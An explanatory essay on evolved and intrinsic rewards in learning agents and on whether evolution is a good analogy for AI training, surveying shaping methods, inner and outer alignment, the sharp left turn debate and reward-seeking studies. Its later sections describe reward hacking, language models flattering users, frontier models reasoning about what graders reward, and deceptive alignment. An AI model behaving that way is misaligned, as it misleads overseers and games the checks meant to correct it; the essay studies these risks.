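Chen and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small maze. The task reward is at the top, and a corridor at the bottom has dots that move at the start of every attempt. The dots always look new, so an agent with an ordinary novelty bonus kept visiting them and neglected the task. With the constraint, α fell at first, which left the agent free to explore. After the agent found the task reward, α rose and the dots had less influence.

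On 61 Atari games, the ordinary bonus did not help overall. A run with the bonus had a 49% chance of beating a run with task reward alone. With the constraint, the chance was 65%. The constrained method also had a 59% chance of beating a bonus that faded on a fixed schedule. In most games α rose over time, but in some it fell, which suggests no single schedule would suit every game. A simpler method that kept the two policies similar, without the constraint, did no better than an ordinary bonus.

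The method doesn't guarantee that the agent loses nothing, because it compares the agent with a second policy that may be bad. This is harmless in a task like Singh and colleagues' worm world, where the fitness-based agent got stuck and the variety reward raised its score. But if both policies get stuck, the comparison won't show that a better one exists. Results were also less consistent with a different curiosity bonus. And the constraint holds the agent to the task reward as written, even if that reward is misspecified.

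### Learning how far to trust a hint

Designers often add hints to a sparse reward, such as a bonus for reaching a halfway point. Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023), in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, have the program learn how much weight each hint deserves. The agent's reward for action a in state s is

r(s, a) = φ₁(s, a) + φ₂(s) × task reward + φ₃(s) × hint

The three φ terms are adjustable. The first can add a separate reward, the second sets the weight on the task, and the third sets the weight on the hint in each state. If φ₃ is negative, a bonus becomes a penalty.

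Gupta and colleagues based their two-level method on the optimal reward idea of Singh and colleagues. At the inner level, the agent learns a policy under the current reward. At the outer level, the program scores that policy by the original task reward alone, calculates how small changes in the φ terms would change the score, and adjusts them. The outer level also subtracts from the score a penalty that grows with the agent's discount factor. This favours rewards that indicate the right action quickly, so that even a short-sighted agent can act well.

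One test used a grid with a reward of 100 at the goal and a hint of 50 for entering the central square, which was meant to draw the agent towards the goal. But with a discount factor γ of 0.99, an agent that steps in and out of the centre forever collects a discounted total of about 2,500. The program learned to penalise entering the square, and the agent stopped stepping in and out of it.

In CartPole, an agent moves a cart to balance a pole, and 500 is a perfect score. Gupta and colleagues gave it hints that rewarded either the moves of a good policy or those of a very bad one:

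| How the hints entered the reward | Good hints | Misleading hints |
|---|---|---|
| Learned weights | 487.2 | 475.5 |
| Simply added | 498.9 | 9.04 |
| Extension of potential-based shaping | 8.98 | 500 |

Adding the hints worked slightly better than learned weights when the hints were good, but failed completely when they were bad. The bottom row looks reversed because these hints depend on actions, which ordinary potential-based shaping doesn't allow. In the extended version, which does allow them, with γ at 0.99 and a hint of 1 for each good move, a good move followed by another gets a reward of 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, a slight penalty.

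The two-level method is therefore the safest choice when the designer doesn't know how good the hints are. It takes more computation, and its mathematics rests on the assumption that the agent finishes learning under each reward before the program evaluates the result, which is false for a robot that dies before it finishes learning. The outer level also takes the task reward as given, so it can correct a bad hint, but if the task reward itself is bad, it would use a good hint to pursue that reward more efficiently.

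### Changing the reward or the world during training

A reward can work at the start of training and fail later, once agents have learned to exploit it. Bailey's RULE dealt with this by revising rewards between generations. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) took a similar approach with language models in *EvoRS*, revising the scoring of writing every five training steps. They found reward hacking in 6.5% of the final outputs, compared with 13.8% under fixed criteria. Using the final scoring system from the start worked less well, so the order of the revisions mattered.

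Revising a reward only helps if evidence from outside the reward shows that it needs changing. In Bailey's world, births and deaths provided that evidence. A program that instead raised or lowered a reward according to how much of it the agents collected might strengthen the behaviour that exploited the reward.

An experimenter can also leave the reward alone and change the environment so that the unwanted behaviour can't last. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) proposes testing whether limited resources would break up the repetitive habits that some internal rewards produce. If the staring forager had a battery that only food could recharge, it would run out of power and die at the glass case. It would learn to leave only if a low battery affected its reward, or if it lived long enough to discover that a dead battery ends the reward. Otherwise the limit would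 act through selection, by removing foragers that stare.

### When to leave the difference alone

Making the internal reward match the fitness measure can reduce fitness. In the R2E comparison, agents that learned from the sparse task signal had the lowest average score, although this signal was the closest to what the designers wanted. Using it instead of a reward found by search would have removed the mismatch but also lost most of the performance.

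Experimenters can test whether a divergence is useful by training new agents on the evolved reward and others on the closest available copy of the fitness measure, in both familiar and changed conditions. The evolved reward may do better in one set of conditions and worse in the other.

Suppose an unusual reward raises fitness by 20% in ordinary arenas and reduces it to zero in one arena out of 100. Average fitness is still 18.8% higher, so keeping the reward makes sense in a simulation. But if the failure means that a heavy robot drives into people, average fitness is the wrong measure, and the experimenter should change the reward or keep the robot out of places where it fails.

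Sometimes a small addition is enough to manage the divergence. In Metoyer's DoorKey runs, penalizing the reset action restored learning while keeping the hand-designed needs. Removing those needs would have eliminated the agents' reason to tamper, but fewer agents would have learned the task.

A difference between reward and fitness that helps an agent may also stop helping as the agent's abilities change. Sorg and colleagues' agents gained nothing from a reward for variety once they could plan eight steps ahead, so an experimenter who improves an agent's memory, senses or planning should repeat the comparison. The difference may also stop helping as a single agent grows up, as with the movement reward in Kanagawa and Doya's world.

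## What evolved agents can and cannot show about trained AI systems

Natural selection favoured people who left descendants, yet many people use contraception and hardly anyone tries to have as many children as possible. Some AI researchers take this as a warning that training an AI system on one objective may likewise produce a system that pursues a different one. Critics reply that evolution and AI training are too different for the comparison to mean much.

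In artificial evolution, researchers can inspect the fitness measure, the inherited reward and the learned behaviour, so they can test some of the premises on each side. They cannot rerun human evolution or inspect the reward function in an ancestor's brain.

### Inner and outer alignment

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the standard terms for this argument. It defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches possible plans or actions for ones that score highly on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but is not an optimizer, because a human designer did the searching.

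If training produces a system that is itself an optimizer, there are two objectives. The base objective is what the training process uses to score the system. The mesa-objective is what the trained system uses to choose its own plans or actions. (The name comes from a Greek word for "below".) Two problems follow:

- Outer alignment means making the base objective match what the programmers want.
- Inner alignment means making the mesa-objective match the base objective.

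In their example, an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It may have learned to go to doors or to go to red things, and its training score is the same either way. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, an agent that learned to go to red things will travel skilfully to a red object instead of a door.

For an evolved agent that learns, the internal reward can be either the inner or the outer objective. It is the inner objective relative to evolution, and it may not match the fitness measure. When the agent learns during its life, the same reward serves as the outer objective, and the goal the agent learns may not match it.

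Hubinger and colleagues use human evolution as an illustration. Plants follow fixed rules that evolution selected, but human brains search for plans and do not score them by how many copies of the person's genes result. In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues say they do not expect the analogy to survive intense scrutiny and offer it mainly to explain the concepts.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" (Hubinger et al., 2019) asks when training will produce an optimizer and what that optimizer's objective will be. Experiments with evolved rewards can help answer only the second question, because the experimenters usually build in the learning algorithm from the start and leave evolution to set what it pursues.

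### Why the argument predicts strange goals

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares draw a much stronger conclusion in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the book's online supplement, explains why they expect trained systems to want odd things. A squirrel that stored nuts as part of a plan to pass on its genes would have to understand winter, hunger and mating. Its ancestors had to survive winters long before they had brains that could plan this way, so selection produced a simple urge to hide nuts. Humans likewise inherited a taste for sugar instead of a concept of nutrition. That taste led people to nourishing food until they invented junk food.

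Yudkowsky and Soares think AI training also strengthens whatever most easily improves the score. For example, training often reinforced language models for flattering users, and the models seem to have acquired an impulse to flatter that persists even when a user is at risk of psychosis. The training data also fits two goals equally well, helping people and getting people to say they were helped. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligent system would inherit many such substitutes for the goals its developers intended, that new technology would let it satisfy the substitutes without meeting those goals, and that human extinction would follow as a side effect.

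Experiments with evolved agents support the premise that selection produces substitute rewards. Kanagawa and Doya's agents evolved a reward for seeing pitfalls, probably because uneaten food piled up around them. Substitutes also arise when the search is thorough. In the boxes experiment, Singh and colleagues searched almost exhaustively and found that a reward for opening boxes beat every reward based on eating alone. A limited learner may need a substitute, so a mismatch is not in itself a sign that training has gone wrong.

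A reward for opening boxes treats a means as an end, which can be risky even when the reward is small. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) constructed a simple case in which even a slight confusion of the two leads to severe misalignment. As a made-up example, suppose an agent earns 1 for unlocking a door, which ends the episode, and 0.02 for every step it holds the key. With a discount factor of 0.99, holding the key forever is worth 0.02/0.01 = 2, so the agent will never unlock the door, although the reward per step is only a fiftieth of the reward for unlocking it. Marklund and colleagues point out that rewards learned from people can contain the same confusion, because these rewards often combine what people want for its own sake with what people want as a means to something else.

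### Selecting genomes and adjusting networks

The "sharp left turn" is a predicted moment when an AI system's abilities suddenly extend to many new areas but its alignment does not. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that evolution is not evidence for this because it works through two levels and AI training usually does not. Evolution selects genomes, each genome builds a brain, and the brain then learns by itself. At two updates a second for 20 years, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates for every generation of evolution. Evolution does not correct a brain while it is learning the wrong thing.

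AI developers mostly use gradient descent, which calculates how a small change to each number in a network would affect the network's score and then adjusts them all. Developers can also stop training, test the network and change what they reward. Pope argues that to reproduce evolution's problem, a developer would have to choose a strange design in which an unsupervised inner learner had an objective that did not mention human values and used vastly more computation than the outer process. Two-level designs exist, but Pope cites one that used 10 to 40 times more computation in its inner loop, and a later study that got about the same performance after removing almost all of the inner loop's computation.

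Pope also denies that modern humans are an example of a system trained in one environment and used in another. Each person's brain learns afresh in the modern world, so ancient and modern people are the results of different training runs. In *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Pope argues that evolution could not penalise a liking for ice cream because there was none in the ancestral environment, whereas developers can penalise behaviour they do not want.

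Several writers have answered Pope. In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, Mowshowitz objects that rejecting an analogy merely because the mechanisms are known to differ would mean discarding most arguments from past cases. Kulveit, in *We don't understand what happened with culture enough*, considers Pope's account of evolutionary history misleading, including the claim that other animals lose everything they learn when a generation dies. A character in Davis's dialogue *The Standard Analogy* accepts that gradient descent and natural selection differ but thinks the differences do not affect the lesson, and calls evolution the only known case of an outer process producing a general intelligence.

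Yudkowsky and Soares agree with Pope that the mechanisms differ but draw the opposite conclusion, that adjusting a network directly makes human-like values less likely. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, also from their supplement, points out that natural selection has to fit everything it learns into a genome of about 750 megabytes. A complete guide to when lying is advantageous would not fit, so selection sometimes produced people who simply care about honesty. Gradient descent can store far more patterns, which makes such a simple solution less necessary.

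Experiments with artificial agents count against some of Pope's reasons but support others. Kanagawa and Doya's agents typically updated their networks only about six times in a life, and some still evolved rewards for wasting energy or eating poison, so such rewards can evolve without a billion inner updates for each outer one. An agent can also learn the wrong goal without two levels of optimization. In CoinRun, the program adjusted the network directly from a correct reward, and the agent still learned to run to the wall instead of the coin.

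Pope's distinction between training runs helps sort these failures. The CoinRun agent was trained in one environment and tested in another. Metoyer trained new agents from scratch on a reward that an evolutionary search had found, and most of them failed when they also had an effortless way to collect that reward. Their situation is closer to that of a modern human, who learns from scratch using inherited rewards. Training from scratch did not help Metoyer's agents because the reward was unsuited to the new conditions.

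The CoinRun experiment also supports Pope's view that developers can intervene. Moving the coin in a small share of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. But the researchers knew what to vary because they were already aware that the coin always lay at the end of the standard levels. Developers of a large model may not know which features of its training happened to occur together.

### Breeding moths and dogs

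Sotala (2023) rejects the premise that evolution optimised humans for fitness. In *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, Sotala imagines a breeder who wants light-coloured moths. The breeder starts with 100 moths, of which 36 have two copies of a gene for lightness, 48 have one and 16 have none. The breeder lets all of the first group, three quarters of the second and half of the third reproduce.

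If each chosen moth contributes 100 copies of the gene to the next generation, in whichever versions it carries, the light version goes from 120 copies to 5,400, a fitness of 45, and the dark version goes from 80 to 2,600, a fitness of 32.5. The breeder was selecting for lightness, and these figures measure only how strongly. The traits favoured by natural selection also change. Soot from factories favoured dark moths, and cleaner air later favoured light ones.

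Sotala concludes that humans largely still want what evolution selected them to want, including sex, children and their children's welfare. They also want other things, and their circumstances affect the balance between these wants. An AI system that developers consistently trained towards one goal might keep that goal more reliably than humans kept any of theirs.

A commenter on the essay replied that the order of causes matters, because a breeder chooses a colour and then arranges who survives, while in the wild survival comes first and determines which colour spreads. The commenter also said the worry is that the same drives lead to different results in a new environment, and that nobody expects old drives to vanish. Sotala accepted this weaker argument, but not the stronger claim that human history shows AI behaviour will become almost unrecognisable.

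*The Evolution Argument Sucks* makes an objection similar to Sotala's, that evolution has no goals and so is a poor stand-in for the formula that scores an AI system in training. Neither objection applies to experiments with a written fitness measure. In the boxes experiment, for example, the measure never changed, but the best reward still differed from it.

The staring forager described earlier also shows why keeping a selected trait may not be enough. It keeps the drive that selection gave it, a liking for the sight of food, but stops eating. Its goal has not changed by Sotala's standard, yet a designer who wanted it to gather food would still consider it a failure.

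*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, makes a more hopeful comparison between AI training and dog breeding. Breeders chose which dogs reproduced and what surroundings they lived in, much as developers choose a model's training data and rewards. Many breeds now rarely attack people unprovoked. The reply concedes that friendly dogs might not make safe superintelligences, since they might, for example, replace humans with owners they liked better.

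Evolutionary robotics is a kind of selective breeding, and it shows that controlling selection does not guarantee the intended behavior. Sims chose both the simulated world and the score, but still bred creatures that fell over instead of walking. This was a failure of outer alignment, because the creatures did well on the formula Sims had written. Sims could watch the creatures and change the test, but this is harder when a system's faults are difficult to see or appear only after its release.

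### Whether humans are a failure or a success

In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, Cannell (2023) accepts the comparison with evolution but thinks it supports optimism. Cannell judges the result by the number of copies of human genes, and by that measure humans score more than 10,000 times as high as a typical species of great ape. If intelligence had commonly turned species away from reproduction, Cannell argues, archaeologists should find the ruins of clever species that died out. Cannell acknowledges that people would not be here to discuss the question if their own ancestors had failed in this way.

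A commenter objected that natural selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, rather than large populations. Such genes can spread even if the species suffers. Suppose animals have an average of 1.2 surviving offspring each, and a new gene gives its carriers 10% more offspring than their neighbours without it. As the gene spreads, it also reduces the number of offspring every animal has, eventually by half. Carriers still have more offspring than non-carriers at every stage, so the gene takes over. By then the average is 1.2 × 1.1 × 0.5 = 0.66, and the population is shrinking. Cannell replied that selection between larger groups works against such genes, and that the right test is whether the species survives.

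Yudkowsky and Soares reject the idea that humans are aligned with natural selection. In *A lot of people want kids*, they point out that sperm banks pay their donors, although a man who cared only about spreading his genes would pay the bank. Between 1950 and 2023, births per woman in the most industrialised regions fell from about three or four to two or fewer. They also imagine a treatment that prevents all disease by replacing a child's DNA with other machinery. They expect most parents would eventually accept it, which would show that people care about children rather than genes.

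Cannell had already argued in the 2023 discussion that predictions about the future are not evidence from history. Another commenter pointed out that human history fits many objectives equally well. For example, the objective might be to maximize the number of DNA molecules, or the number of copies of anything that does the same job as DNA. If people gave up DNA, they would score zero on the first objective but could still score highly on the second.

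A written fitness measure removes this particular ambiguity. It partly returns when survival is the only test, because a reward can help individuals breed while endangering their population. Artificial populations have also collapsed in the way Cannell does not find in the historical record. For example, Bailey's populations with fixed rewards all died out as useless coins became more common.

Bailey raised the supply of coins on purpose, so the results do not show that such collapses are likely. Most populations survived a slow increase if mothers could pass on revised rewards. That fits Cannell's view that evolution adjusted human motives as human abilities grew. But when the supply rose faster, some populations died out despite the revisions. Whether inherited rewards can adapt in time therefore depends partly on how fast conditions change.

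### Whether trained agents want reward

In the argument from evolution, an AI system fails to adopt the objective it was trained on. An older worry is that it will seek reward for its own sake. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) disputes this older worry, arguing that reward "chisels" patterns of thought into the agent. If a developer rewards a robot for putting away rubbish, the reward strengthens whichever parts of the network led the robot to recognise the rubbish, move towards it and put it away. The robot may end up wanting to clear rubbish, or doing so by habit, without valuing reward.

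The CoinRun agents fit this description, since they pursued the wall and ignored the object that earned reward. So do the agents in Brown and Young's mazes that kept preferring features that no longer earned reward.

Whether Turner's claim applies depends on how the agent works. Sorg and colleagues built a reward function into their foragers' planning, and the foragers chose whichever plan it scored highest, so reward was their target by design. A Q-learner is similar, because it usually takes the action with the highest estimated reward. Turner's argument applies more naturally to a network that is only adjusted by training, with no explicit instruction to predict or maximise reward.

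Even such a network might learn to pursue reward. *When is reward ever the optimization target* describes a network trained with REINFORCE, a simple algorithm that makes rewarded actions more likely. In the task, the correct choice sometimes switches. Suppose the correct choice is rewarded half the time and the wrong one never is. Five tries in a row without reward then multiply the odds that a switch has happened by 32. A network could learn to calculate this and change its choice at the best moment. It would then have a model of the environment and use it to maximise reward, even though REINFORCE itself has no such model.

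Researchers have begun to test large models directly for reward-seeking, in which a model forms an idea of what grades it and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. In 2026, some frontier models still in training reasoned explicitly about what their grader would reward, without any special prompt. That reasoning alone is an unreliable measure of reward-seeking, so Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) developed a method that gives models contrasting beliefs, described in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* warns against looking only for a desire for reward, because some closely related motives may be at least as plausible and carry different risks.

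Turner's argument and the argument from evolution are compatible, and both imply that developers cannot infer a system's goals from the formula used to train it. Turner's argument makes one particular bad goal less certain, but does not imply that the goal the system learns instead will be good.

### From small agents to large models

One commenter on Cannell's essay tried to separate claims that people were conflating. In the commenter's view, a system trained on an objective may or may not want that objective. The difficult questions are how often it will fail badly, and whether a system that wants something close to the objective will still achieve plenty of it.

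In evolved agents, the answer to the second question depends on the conditions. The reward for opening boxes helped agents eat, while the staring forager's reward would make it starve. Neither case provides a general failure rate, because the experimenters chose the worlds, the learners and the possible rewards. The commenter refused to give a general probability of catastrophic failure for AI systems without details of the learning algorithm, but guessed about 50% for the algorithms they expected developers to use.

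In a 2026 study, Shkolnikov uses evolved agents to draw lessons for AI. The sensing controllers had only 20 adjustable numbers. When Shkolnikov swapped the left and right signals from the food sensor, a population that had stopped evolving steered away from food, while one still evolving acquired a new response. Shkolnikov infers that AI agents may need a similar inner drive to keep adapting after their release, and that developers would then have to control the whole continuing system, including its memory and permissions. The study did not test such a drive with a language model, so the results support the idea of continued adaptation much better than they support the proposed safeguards.

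The number of drives may matter too. Kanagawa and Doya's prey had four reward weights and Bailey's agents had seven, so a researcher can change one and observe the effect. A large model has billions of parameters and no labelled list of drives. Many drives could conflict in ways that a four-weight agent cannot show, but they could also make behaviour more robust. Sotala points out that people want sex, want children and want to protect them, so contraception does not remove every motive for raising a family. Researchers could test whether overlapping drives add robustness by evolving agents with several overlapping rewards and then making one reward misleading.

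The biggest difference is that none of these agents could understand its fitness measure. Kanagawa and Doya's prey learned from food and nearby animals, and had no concept of the formula for births. A language model can explain inclusive fitness and describe what its developers want. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* argues that training can connect such concepts to a model's motives, which neither natural selection nor a dog breeder could do through a genome. It also accepts that a model may understand its developers' intentions without adopting them.

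A system that understands its training objective creates a further danger that simple agents cannot reproduce. It may pursue the objective, and score well in training, only as a means to a different goal of its own, which Hubinger and colleagues call deceptive alignment. CoinRun may therefore not settle the argument for either side, because a sceptic can say that its agents were too simple to understand what the reward was for, and a pessimist can say that they were too simple to hide a different goal.

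Large models also behave in ways that none of these analogies would predict. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* cites emergent misalignment, in which narrow training causes broad changes in a model's character. A few recent rewards do not usually change a person's values so broadly. The effect may be peculiar to gradient descent, in which case experiments on evolved foragers would not reveal it.
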